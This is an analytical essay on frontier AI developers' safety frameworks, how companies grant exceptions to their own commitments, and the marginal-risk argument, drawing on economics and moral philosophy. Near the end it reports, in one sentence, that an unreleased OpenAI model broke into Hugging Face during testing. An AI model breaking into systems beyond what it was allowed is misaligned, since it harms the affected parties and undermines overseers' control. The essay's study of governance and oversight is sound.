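# Independent review of AI developers' exceptions to their own safety commitments

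## Safety commitments and four ways of departing from them

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish safety frameworks, which are documents that set rules for their own conduct. The rules concern severe dangers, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. In its framework, a company promises to have certain precautions in place before it releases a model. Each promise in the framework is a safety commitment. The company usually also decides when to make exceptions to its own rules. Independent review would let someone outside the company check whether its reasons for an exception are good enough.

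### How a safety framework works

The idea for these frameworks came from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the proposal to 2023. Anthropic published the first framework on September 19 of that year, and the changelog in the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), lists eight revisions since then. OpenAI dates its first framework to December 2023 in an update on its voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025), and Google DeepMind dates its first to May 17, 2024. That same month, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks, although twenty companies had promised one.

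Companies had more than one reason to write their safety commitments. The stated purpose is to keep the risk from their models at an acceptable level. OpenAI says it also wants the public, governments and other developers to be able to trust that it follows its policy. Anthropic says that safety work can conflict with a company's immediate commercial priorities, and that a published goal helps get the work done when people inside would otherwise put it off. California has since made such commitments a legal duty for large developers.

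The core of a framework is a promise that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will have certain protections in place before it goes further. The level of ability that triggers the promise is called a capability threshold, and the protections are called safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for each danger it tracks. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" when it can give real help to a novice (someone with basic training in the field) who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model, and security controls against theft. A model reaches "Critical" if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release, and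 it promises to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

To decide whether to release a model, OpenAI first runs automated tests and records the results in a Capabilities Report. An internal committee reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works and the remaining risk. The committee then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards, and the company's leadership decides. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, describes this sequence in its comparison of frameworks for GPT-5, which the committee placed at High. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on September 1, 2026 that Astra was the first model it had placed at Critical, for its ability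 to find and exploit unknown security flaws.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the procedure it announced in February 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025), its staff prepare a safety case for a model that reaches one of these levels. A safety case is a checkable argument that the safeguards have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level.

Much of what a safety framework contains is not a commitment. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals "against which we will openly grade our progress" and expressly not as hard commitments. Missing one of those goals would not break a commitment. So anyone reviewing an alleged exception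 has to establish early on whether there was a commitment. By METR's count, all twelve frameworks contain terms for updating the text, while nine state conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development.

### Four departures and a plain breach

Suppose a company adopts the rule "no release until outside testers fail to break the filter", where the filter is a program that blocks answers about weapons. The company hires testers for two weeks, and on the ninth day they get the model to give them a recipe that the filter should have blocked. The company releases the model anyway. An outsider who knows only this cannot tell what kind of departure it was, because five different things may have happened inside the company.

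The company may have used a written exception clause. For example, its framework may have said from the start that it can skip the test in a public-health emergency, provided that only hospitals get access. If an epidemic breaks out and the company invokes the clause, it accepts that the rule covers this release, and the rule stays in force for the next one. OpenAI's framework contains a clause of this type, which applies when another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own safeguards in that area, but only if it has rigorously confirmed the facts, judges that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announces the change publicly, and stays more protective than the other developer. This clause is based on the marginal-risk argument, which is that a departure adds little danger because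 rivals' models already pose the same danger.

If the framework has no such clause, the chief executive may sign a waiver exempting this model from the rule once, on the grounds that a repair would take a month and the weakness looks minor. The rule remains in place here too, but nobody wrote down in advance when it could be waived, so the company makes up its reasons under the pressure of the case. From here on, "exception" means either the use of a written clause or a waiver.

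Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sets out a procedure for waivers in its framework, but Anthropic has an arrangement that partly serves the same purpose. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on its models, and it promises either to keep to the protections described there or to track and report noteworthy deviations. A deviation that Anthropic tracks and reports therefore does not break the promise.

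A company reinterprets a commitment when it leaves the rule unchanged but decides that the rule does not apply to the case at hand. It might decide that the testers did not "break" the filter, because the recipe lacked a step, or that giving the model to five hundred business customers is not a "release". By its own account, it has then kept its rule. Interpretation is not dishonest in itself, since every rule needs someone to interpret it, and the frameworks assign that job. At Anthropic a designated officer makes judgement calls on what the policy means, and at OpenAI the internal committee decides in doubtful cases whether the framework covers a model. Real commitments also leave far more room for interpretation than the invented one. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and two honest people could disagree about whether the same filter meets that standard.

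The fourth course is an amendment. The company changes the rule to "no release until outside testers have examined the filter", publishes the new version and releases the model, which now complies. Unlike an exception, the change also covers every later model. Developers say from the outset that they will amend their rules, and Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their frameworks as living documents. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the designated officer propose a change, the board approves it, and the company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. At OpenAI, the committee recommends a change and the leadership decides. OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

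In a plain breach, the developer releases the model against a rule that covers the release, and nobody invokes an exception clause, signs a waiver, claims a different reading of the rule or changes its text. The breach may be deliberate, or it may happen because the launch team never asked whether the testers had finished, in which case there was no decision to justify.

These four departures can be hard to tell apart in practice. A waiver has to come before the act and from someone entitled to grant it, so one that the chief executive signs a week after the release is still a breach. If the company amends the rule on Monday, releases the model on Tuesday and restores the old text on Friday, it has in effect granted itself a waiver. If it interprets "release" in a way that no ordinary user of the word would accept, the interpretation is hard to distinguish from a breach that the company denies.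 OpenAI's clause is also a borderline case, because it lets the company adjust the safeguards it requires "in that capability area", and an adjustment that broad could outlast the model that prompted it and work like an amendment.

A company that relies on a written exception clause or a waiver admits that its rule applied and that it did something else, so it owes a reason that a reviewer can examine. If it reinterprets or amends the rule instead, it makes no such admission and may never write down its reasons.

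### Who decides inside the main developers

Under Anthropic's policy of July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of putting the policy into practice, decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and whether development or release may go ahead. They then pass the report and their decision to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect part of its board. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Trust. Anthropic also briefs the Trust regularly, and the Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report and veto the choice of reviewers. When the marginal-risk argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

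OpenAI's internal committee is the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from different parts of the company. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, appoints members for one-year terms, may reappoint them, and picks the chair, who has the final say within the Group. The Group makes assessments and recommendations, but leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, oversees these decisions through its Safety and Security Committee.

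OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review at each step from research to staff use to public release. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves it unclear whether every determination goes to the Group. Under the 2025 framework, the Group receives the reports on every release that the framework covers.

Google divides the work among more bodies, and their names have changed. The Future of Life Institute records that Google's February 2025 framework named three councils that might approve the response when a model crosses a threshold: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Google (2026) describes its 2026 practice as including a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, which approves model releases, and an AGI Futures Council,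 made up of Google senior managers and board members of its parent company, Alphabet. Google DeepMind added a governance section to its framework in April 2026. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found that section thin and the framework as a whole still dependent on internal judgement.

Everyone in these bodies works for the company, sits on its board or its parent's, or belongs to a trust that the company set up. The trustees and some directors have some independence because they are removed from the daily business, but none of them is an outside reviewer.

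### Self-certification and the kinds of review

Self-certification means that the developer declares the conditions for an exception met, and nobody outside has to agree. OpenAI's clause on rivals' models works this way on its most important condition, because OpenAI judges whether lower safeguards would raise the overall risk. OpenAI promises to share information supporting its claim that it remains more protective than the other developer, so outsiders may be able to check that claim, but no part of the exception requires their approval.

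Three kinds of outside check could supplement or replace the developer's own assurances. The best developed is the compliance review, which checks whether the company did what its framework says. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) argues for such reviews because the people who carry out a framework have information that almost everyone else lacks, including customers, governments, and often the company's own board. The paper uses "review" rather than "audit" because an audit typically tests compliance with the law and follows a more formal procedure. Anthropic has promised to commission a compliance review about once a year, limited to its main procedural commitments.

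In an adequacy review, as Homewood and colleagues define it, the reviewer judges whether the framework and the company's implementation of it are good enough to contain the danger. OpenAI wrote a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It has promised a yearly assessment of that framework that includes adequacy, but it carries out the assessment itself.

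In a merits review, reviewers judge whether the reasons for an exception are good enough. The closest current practice is the external review of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which the company describes as an experiment. Outsiders comment publicly on the strength of the company's reasoning and say where they disagree. Anthropic must hold such a review when a report covers models above a certain threshold and its public version omits important information. The company's own officers and directors, or the Trust, judge whether those conditions are met, so triggering the review also involves some self-certification.

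If the chief executive signed the waiver under the invented rule, a compliance reviewer would establish that the testers broke the filter, that the rule therefore forbade the release, and that the note bears the right signature and date. A merits reviewer would ask whether the weakness was in fact minor and whether a month's delay would have had significant consequences. An adequacy reviewer would examine the rule rather than this release, and ask whether two weeks of testing can show that a filter is safe. If the company had amended its rule the day before to allow the release, the compliance reviewer would have found no violation, even though the testers had already broken the filter.

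## When breaking one's own rule can be justified

A merits reviewer needs a standard for judging reasons like those in the hypothetical waiver, that a repair would take a month and that the weakness looked minor. Asking only whether releasing the model did more good than harm on the day is too lenient for a broken promise, because it leaves out whatever the promise had already achieved.

### Why a good decision can defeat a good promise

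In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to untie him. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Krzysztof Pelc (2026) asks his students of political economy how the crew know which Ulysses to trust. The earlier and later orders are both clear, and both come from their captain.

When a person's earlier and later judgments conflict, the traditional answer is to trust the earlier one. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) examines the view that people bind themselves when calm to prevent decisions they would make when agitated. *Ulysses Unbound* (Elster, 2009) reports that many writers think of constitutions this way too, with a people binding itself because it can predict that it will sometimes decide unwisely. A developer does something similar when it writes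 its safety framework before it has a finished model and impatient customers.

A developer cannot justify an exception just by showing that it decided calmly. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains why. Suppose a government does not want houses in a flood plain and announces that it will never build levees there. People expect the government to protect houses once they are built, because protection will then be the best choice. So they build, and the government pays for the levees. The same problem arises with patents. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but a government that always allowed this would remove much of the incentive to invent.

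The mathematics is short. Let S be the benefit to society, p₂ the policy in the second of two periods, and x₁ and x₂ what people do in each period. A government that decides afresh in the second period picks the p₂ that satisfies

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂p₂ + ∂S/∂p₂ = 0.

The plan that is best from the start has to satisfy a longer equation:

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂p₂ + ∂S/∂p₂ + ∂x₁/∂p₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁) = 0.

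The additional term is the effect of the expected policy on people's earlier behaviour, multiplied by the value of that behaviour. By the second period that behaviour is past, so a government that chooses its policy afresh drops the term. Economists call this time inconsistency, and the background paper to Kydland and Prescott's Nobel Prize (2004) describes it as the key insight of their article. Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness is not the cause, since their government takes the whole future into account. The result also doesn't depend on greedy rulers or conflict among citizens, and Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that it arises even in a society of identical households.

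A safety commitment can fail in the same way. Suppose that because of the promised two-week test, hospitals bought the model, cautious engineers joined the company and legislators put off a bill. By launch day the company already has these benefits, so it has only to weigh the harm of delay against a risk that looks small, and it may find reason to release every time. Once outsiders notice the pattern, they stop relying on the promise. The framework then gives nobody any assurance, even if the company judged each release honestly and correctly.

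The argument does not apply to a rule that nobody's behaviour depends on, because the additional term in the equation is then zero and breaking the rule does no harm of this kind. An obscure rule about the format of an internal report is probably like that, but people's behaviour does depend on a published promise about biological weapons.

### When a rule with exceptions does better

A rule without exceptions can be hard to believe, because people can imagine situations in which its author would break it. *Credibility of Policies versus Credibility of Policymakers* argues that even a "tough" policymaker may abandon an announced currency policy if unemployment rises far enough. Stronger commitments are also more damaging to break, and according to Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, this is a key reason why policymakers avoid them. A developer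 could protect itself in the same way, by promising "appropriate" testing rather than a test it could fail.

Treaties often include an escape clause. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) defines this as a provision that lets a country suspend a concession without violating or ending the agreement. The paper argues that many trade agreements would have been politically impossible without one, because governments cannot foresee how hard domestic industries will press them for protection.

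Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, works out when an escape clause is worth having. In his model, a government can hold its exchange rate fixed, which keeps inflation down, or devalue, which raises employment if workers did not expect it. Workers agree their wages in advance, so if they expect a devaluation they ask for higher wages, and the government gets inflation without the extra jobs. A government under a rigid rule never devalues, while one with full discretion does what seems best in each period. With an escape clause, the government holds the rate unless employment suffers a shock above a set size.

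Obstfeld measures how much worse each arrangement does than an ideal government that can bind itself to the best possible rule. He expresses this loss as the percentage by which shocks would have to grow for the ideal government to do equally badly. In his first example the loss is 41.4 percent under the rigid rule, 32.3 percent under discretion and 25.6 percent under the best escape clause, which the government uses in about 31 percent of periods. The clause does better than discretion because workers expect less devaluation (0.4 percent per period against 0.75), and better than the rigid rule because the government can still respond when a shock is severe.

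These figures assume that the government uses the clause only above the threshold. If it decides for itself when to use the clause, it again has a reason to use it too often. Obstfeld's remedy is a fixed personal penalty for each use, large enough that the clause is worth using only after a severe shock. The penalty has to fall on the person who decides, as a salary cut would, because a loss to society does not correct that person's incentives.

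A personal penalty for breaking the rule can fail even when it is set at the right level. Obstfeld gives an example in which the temptation to devalue is stronger and the government is readier to give way to what people expect. The same penalty can then lead to two outcomes. If workers expect devaluation to be rare, it happens in 13.5 percent of periods and the loss is 190 percent, compared with 216 percent under a rigid rule. If they expect it often, wages rise, which puts jobs at risk unless the government devalues, and it does so in 44.6 percent of periods. The loss is then 265 percent, so society would have been better off with the rigid rule than with an escape clause.

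If a developer's sales team expects the company to waive a safety test, it could promise customers a launch date that leaves no time for testing. Keeping the rule would then mean breaking contracts. The chief executive could truthfully write in the waiver that delay would be very costly, even though the expectation of a waiver created that cost.

Rosendorff and Milner also find that the penalty for using an escape clause must be neither too low nor too high. If it is too low, countries invoke the clause constantly and the agreement achieves little. If it is too high, they abandon the agreement when a severe shock comes. Under world trade rules, a country that invokes the main escape clause must compensate the exporters it harms or accept equivalent retaliation. Governments can avoid both by accusing the exporter of unfair pricing, which is why some economists call anti-dumping law a poor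 man's escape clause. A developer that must announce its exceptions but can reinterpret its rules silently has a similar reason to reinterpret them instead.

Announcing an exception harms a developer only if somebody objects. Susanne Lohmann, who studies how audiences keep institutions to their commitments, observes that some departures from a commitment destroy an institution's credibility while others draw little protest. For most developers, the consequences of an exception are therefore uncertain and depend on how closely outsiders are watching.

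All of this comes from models of currencies and tariffs, and Obstfeld's numbers are examples of what can happen, not estimates of how often it does. More seriously, the damage from a bad devaluation passes, but if a released model helps someone start an epidemic, returning to the rule later cannot undo the harm. Some agreements about grave dangers have no escape clauses. Rosendorff and Milner mention the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons. So the economics supports exceptions to safety commitments in general, but less strongly where a single mistake could be catastrophic.

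### The tests of Gert and Bok

A developer can use economics to decide what kind of exception clause to write, but not to decide whether it may use the clause in a particular case or depart from a rule that has no such clause. The philosophers Bernard Gert and Sissela Bok offer tests for those decisions.

Gert's *How common morality relates to business and the professions* lists ten moral rules, including "Keep your promises" and "Do not deceive". Breaking one of them is wrong without an adequate justification, and most people would agree that someone may break a trivial promise to help an injured person. Gert uses a two-step procedure to determine whether a justification is adequate.

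The first step is to describe the act using only its morally relevant features. Gert finds these by asking which rule the act breaks, what harms it causes, avoids and prevents, and what the people harmed believe and want. He also asks whether one party has special duties to another, what goods result, whether the act prevents or punishes someone else's violation, and whether there is a morally better alternative. Finally, he asks whether the person acts intentionally or only knowingly, and whether there is an emergency. Two acts with the same answers are the same kind of violation, whoever commits them.

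The second step is to compare two imagined worlds, one where everyone knows that this kind of violation is allowed and one where everyone knows that it is not. If the first world would be worse, an impartial person cannot favour the violation. Gert calls being willing to live in the first world "publicly allowing" the violation. Someone who breaks a rule without being willing to live in that world is making a special exception for himself, which Gert calls acting arrogantly.

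Keulartz, in a comment on Gert, reads the theory as a form of rule consequentialism, which judges acts by the results of having a general rule about them. He thinks the weight it gives to publicity sets it apart. That weight also connects it to Kydland and Prescott. Gert's second step requires a developer to count the effect on people who rely on the rule, which the developer would leave out if it looked only at today's release.

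Bok's test comes from *Lying*, her book on when deception is justified. Stein's *Test to Determine Whether One Should Lie* sets it out for counsellors. They first ask whether a truthful alternative would work, and if one would, they must take it. Then they consider the moral arguments for and against the lie. Finally, they ask how the public would react if it knew they had chosen to lie in these circumstances. For Bok, that public must include the people being lied to, so imagining only sympathetic colleagues is not enough.

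Breaking a safety commitment is not in itself a lie. *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life* repeats Bok's definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive. Her test still applies, with the change that the developer must first look for an alternative that keeps the commitment. Bok's and Gert's tests also differ in whose agreement counts. Gert relies on informed, impartial and rational people, and a chief executive can decide alone what such people would accept. Bok's audience has its own interests and grievances and may be badly informed, but it is more likely to raise an objection that the company has missed.

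### A live flaw, a secret and a revenue target

Suppose a developer has promised two weeks of outside testing before it releases any new version of its model. It then learns that users have found a phrase that makes the current version explain how to produce a toxic gas, and that the phrase is spreading. Its engineers fix the problem within a day. The company releases the fixed version untested, says so publicly, and asks the testers to start that afternoon.

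Under Gert's first step, the company is breaking a promise and may also be raising the risk of harm, since an untested repair can introduce a worse flaw. But it is also preventing harm that is already under way, and there is an emergency. The most important question is whether the company has alternatives. If it can go back to an older version without the flaw, or switch the model off for two weeks, it can stop the harm and keep its promise, in which case the exception fails both tests. So suppose that every older version has the same flaw and that hospitals depend on the model for urgent work.

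For the second step, the company has to describe the kind of violation that everyone would know is allowed. "Developers may skip tests for safety reasons" is too broad, because a developer can find a safety reason for almost any release. A narrower version might pass if it let a developer skip the test only when the release does nothing but repair a flaw that is already doing harm, and no tested alternative would stop the harm. If every developer knew that this was allowed, flaws would get repaired sooner and little else would change. Bok's public would include people who could be exposed to the gas as well as the hospitals' patients. They would probably accept the narrow version but insist that the testing still take place.

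Now suppose that the company releases the same repair and tells nobody. Gert requires only that the company be willing for everyone to know that acts of this kind are allowed, so it could meet this requirement without announcing what it did. But silence makes this a different kind of act. Customers can still read in the published framework that outsiders tested this version, so the company is now deceiving them as well as breaking a promise. If everyone knew that developers may skip tests and conceal it, no published test would reassure anyone. In a passage quoted in WWURA's *Lying*, a review of her book, Bok writes that liars prefer "free-rider" status, meaning that they want the benefits of lying without the risk of others lying to them. Similarly, a company that hides its exceptions enjoys the trust that its rule earns without having to keep the rule.

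The one respectable reason to keep an emergency repair secret is that announcing it could draw attackers to the flaw before every customer has installed the repair. This justifies delaying disclosure, but not withholding it permanently. A developer can publicly commit in advance to disclosing emergency repairs within, say, thirty days, and people can then accept the practice without knowing about each case as it happens.

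In the last case there is no flaw. The company skips the test on a new version because the quarter ends on Friday and it will otherwise miss its revenue target. Skipping the test prevents no harm to anyone outside the company, there is no emergency, and waiting two weeks would be better. If everyone knew that developers may drop a test whenever it costs them revenue, the test would bind them only when it cost them little. A chief executive might answer that the revenue pays for safety research, but any developer with a research budget could give that reason in any quarter, so publicly allowing it would end the rule. The related argument that rivals who are less careful will take the market needs separate examination.

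None of the ten questions in Gert's procedure is about motive, so the narrow emergency repair is still justified if it also saves the quarter's revenue. In that case, a reviewer would have reason to check more carefully that the emergency was real.

The tests are better at ruling exceptions out than at showing that they are justified. Gert accepts that informed and impartial people can disagree, because they rank harms differently or hold different beliefs about how others would behave if a violation were allowed. The review of Gert's *Common Morality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that such disagreement need not come from an intellectual or moral defect. An executive and a reviewer might both be fair-minded and still disagree about whether other developers would abuse an exception for repairs. The results also depend on the facts used in the tests, and only the company may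 know whether an older version had the flaw.

### Being right and having the authority

Suppose the company's emergency repair works, the risk was as low as the company believed, and any impartial person with the same evidence would have made the same choice. The exception was then correct, but the company may still have lacked the authority to make it. People who have never used the model would have suffered if the repair had made it more dangerous, and they had no say. An exception is legitimate if whoever grants it has the authority to impose that risk on others. This is separate from whether the exception is correct, since a legitimate authority can still choose badly.

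Gert's account helps show where authority is needed. He holds that no vote can make an unacceptable option acceptable, since a majority can vote to take away a minority's freedom for no good reason. But when several options are acceptable and people rank the harms differently, voting is an acceptable way to choose, and may be the best one. In his example of the speed limit, some people would accept more road deaths so that millions can drive faster, others would not, and the political system decides. Whether to risk a small chance of catastrophe for a large and fairly certain benefit is the same sort of question, and a developer that settles it alone imposes its own ranking on everyone else.

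Companies have a strong reply, which is that they impose risks on strangers every day. A haulage firm sends lorries past schools and a chemical plant stores chlorine near houses without asking each neighbour for permission. The law sets limits and the courts award damages, but the firm decides what to do within those limits. A developer can add that it adopted its test voluntarily. Since the public had no vote on that promise, it is hard to see why it should vote on an exception.

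The first part of this reply works only where the law has dealt with the risk. The haulage firm can drive past the school because a public authority has set the speed limit, licensed the driver and required insurance, so the firm is acting within a ranking of harms that others chose. Where the law leaves the acceptable level of danger to the developer's own framework, the developer has no such public decision to rely on. Damages also work poorly for the dangers that frameworks cover. A court can make a haulier pay for a broken leg, but no developer could pay for an epidemic, and investigators might never trace the outbreak to its model.

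The point about voluntary promises does not account for what people did because of the promise. If legislators held back because the company had promised outside tests, dropping those tests leaves the public worse off than if the company had never promised them. Kydland and Prescott's additional term measures that kind of loss. The point does hold for small risks. A developer needs no public mandate to skip a test for a flaw that could at worst make the model give rude answers. The need for outside authority grows with the severity of the harm and is greatest where the people exposed cannot avoid the risk and no law has set a limit.

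### The conditions that follow

A justified exception has to be necessary. Both Gert and Bok require the company to look for a way to keep the commitment, including by switching the model off or waiting. The chief executive's waiver for the filter doesn't meet this requirement, because the company could have waited a month and the note contained no mention of anyone the delay would harm.

The company should also depart from its rule no more than necessary. If the emergency justifies releasing a repair before the test, it does not justify adding new features to the release or cancelling the test. The harm the company prevents must outweigh the risk it adds, and it must be acting for a reason it would accept from any other developer in the same position.

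The company has to make the exception public, with enough detail for the people affected to dispute it. If the details would help attackers, it can delay publication for a period it set in advance. Each exception also needs an end date, after which the rule applies again unless someone makes a new case for the exception. In Rosendorff and Milner's model of trade agreements, exceptions are also temporary. A country protects an industry for one period, pays the penalty and returns to the agreement.

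The people who decide to use an exception should also lose something by doing so, because otherwise outsiders cannot tell a severe case from a convenient one. *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* describes such a design for central banks. A government appoints a banker who is stricter about inflation than it is, and can dismiss the banker only by accepting some loss itself. In ordinary times the banker's strictness keeps inflation low, and in an extreme crisis the threat of dismissal forces the banker to give way. If the possible harm is grave and falls on people who had no say, someone in authority outside the company should also agree before the exception takes effect. This may be impossible in an emergency that lasts hours, so the developer needs to have obtained agreement in advance to a narrow clause that covers the case.

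## The argument that rivals will go ahead anyway

If a less careful rival has already released an equally dangerous model, a developer has a better reason to skip a safety test than a missed revenue target. Keeping the safeguard would delay the developer and lose it customers, while anyone with bad intentions could use the rival's model instead. This is the marginal-risk argument, and developers have written it into their frameworks more often than any other justification. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, found some comparison with competitors in at least six of thirteen frameworks: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

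Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to some baseline, whereas absolute risk is the total. Developers often compare a model with the tools of an earlier year, which is sensible because it shows how much risk AI has added since then. Using a competitor's current model as the baseline is unusual. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because another airline had killed more people. European transport rules do compare new systems with existing ones, but as a minimum standard, under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the state of the art. Biologists sometimes reason more like AI developers, since one more laboratory working on a virus adds little risk if several already have it, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

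### OpenAI's clause

When OpenAI introduced its clause in April 2025, it said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this line and quoted a response from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

The framework's conditions are stricter than that summary. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, so a forecast is not enough. However, the rival only needs to have developed its model, even though an attacker who cannot steal an unreleased model can make little use of it.

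The limit on added risk is vague. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it does not define what would "meaningfully increase" the risk of such harm. If the chance rose from 1 percent to 1.5 percent, OpenAI could decide whether or not to call that meaningful.

OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the other developer to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", but it does not say who will receive the evidence that it has done so. The clause also sets no deadline for the public announcement. If the other developer repairs its safeguards, OpenAI has no stated duty to restore its own.

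OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk from other developers' models that have crossed the same thresholds. It assesses this risk using public evidence about their safeguards, a lower standard than rigorous confirmation. The Group could therefore accept a weaker filter because rivals' filters are weak, and this would not count as an exception. OpenAI would still publish its reasoning for a major release, possibly with redactions, but it would not have to announce an adjustment or show that it remained more protective than anyone else.

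The clause still appears to be in force. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework on August 18, 2026. It did so because Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks and because an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Neither reason has to do with competitors. On September 1, OpenAI still applied the existing framework to Astra. Four weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for its training practices. It does not appear to have published a replacement for the clause since then.

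### Google DeepMind, Meta and others

In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, which made much of the framework conditional. According to Williams and colleagues, it removed that line in September 2025 but kept a narrower one about security against theft. This line allows it to lower the recommended security level if a model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security". There is a good case for this, since guarding a model closely achieves little if thieves can download an equivalent one. These terms are from the September 2025 version, which Google DeepMind revised in April 2026.

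Meta's framework of February 2025 builds the comparison with rivals into its threshold. A model reaches Meta's critical level only if a specified catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". A rival's unguarded model could therefore keep Meta's own model below that level, and Meta would have no rule to relax and nothing to announce. OpenAI's clause instead allows OpenAI to respond to such a rival by relaxing a rule that still applies.

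Microsoft and Amazon compare a model's capabilities with what is already available. Microsoft's comparison includes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Neither company explains in detail whether it could lower its own safeguards if a rival's were weak.

### How the comparison became routine at Anthropic

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its own restrictions in response to a rival only in an "extreme emergency", and only in consultation with governments. Its example was a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to stop. By October 2024, as Williams and colleagues recount, the policy no longer required an emergency. Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic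 would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

Both versions had a true exception clause in a rule requiring certain safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced most of those requirements, arguing that the danger depends on all developers together. The policy therefore no longer has a general rule of that kind to relax. Comparison with rivals is now one of the ordinary considerations in a Risk Report.

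Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Those risks may not all be unavoidable, because one developer's actions may affect what others release.

Every Risk Report must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic takes on further duties if it determines that AI systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk analysis. It must then address four matters:

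- what it knows about how its capabilities and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors
- how that comparison affected its risk assessment
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its existing models or building more capable ones
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

All four are duties to explain. Anthropic doesn't specify how small its added risk must be, whereas OpenAI's clause at least forbids a meaningful increase. But Anthropic promises to say when it thinks a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is limited. Readers can then see how large the total risk is before deciding whether the risk Anthropic adds is acceptable.

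Appendix A of the policy adds promises for three scenarios. Two concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or that coincide with a dramatic acceleration in AI progress probably caused by automated research.

If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release as needed, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If rivals also have such models or soon will, and Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them can make that strong argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, delaying if necessary. If a competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower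 cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are each a few months from a highly capable model. One rival has excellent safeguards and the other publishes almost nothing. Anthropic has no clear lead and no strong evidence that both rivals are safe, so neither promise to delay in Appendix A applies. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the appendix does not cover, and it has separate plans to maintain its protections against biological and chemical weapons whatever other companies do. Still, Appendix A contains no promise to wait when a careful developer faces a close and possibly careless rival, which is when the marginal-risk argument is most tempting.

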